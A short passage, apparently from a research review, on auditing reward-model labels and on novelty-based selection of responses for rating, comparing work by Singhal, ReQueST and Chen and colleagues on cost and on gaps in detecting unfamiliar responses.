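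Singhal and colleagues used their audit only to measure errors, not to train the ensemble, so they did not test whether training on the audit labels would correct those errors. Their random routing experiment suggests keeping audits small, since replacing all the disagreement-based questions with random ones lowered the win rate. Auditing 5% of AERO's predicted labels in those three runs would have taken about 5,000 labels on top of the 81,800 it used.

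A novelty check, like ReQueST's search for novelty, is more targeted because it selects responses unlike any already labelled. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they chose which responses GPT should rate. They represented each candidate as a list of numbers taken from a language model, then picked a set that left no candidate far from a rated one. This added 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on MMLU compared with random on-policy choice. The gain is small, and it measures the final policy rather than the evaluator's errors on unfamiliar responses.

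One of Chen and colleagues' two versions of such a check measured only the distance between prompts, so it would not react to a new kind of response to a familiar prompt. The other version included the response, but it still wouldn't count an invented reference as new if the numbers representing it were nearly the same as those for a real one.
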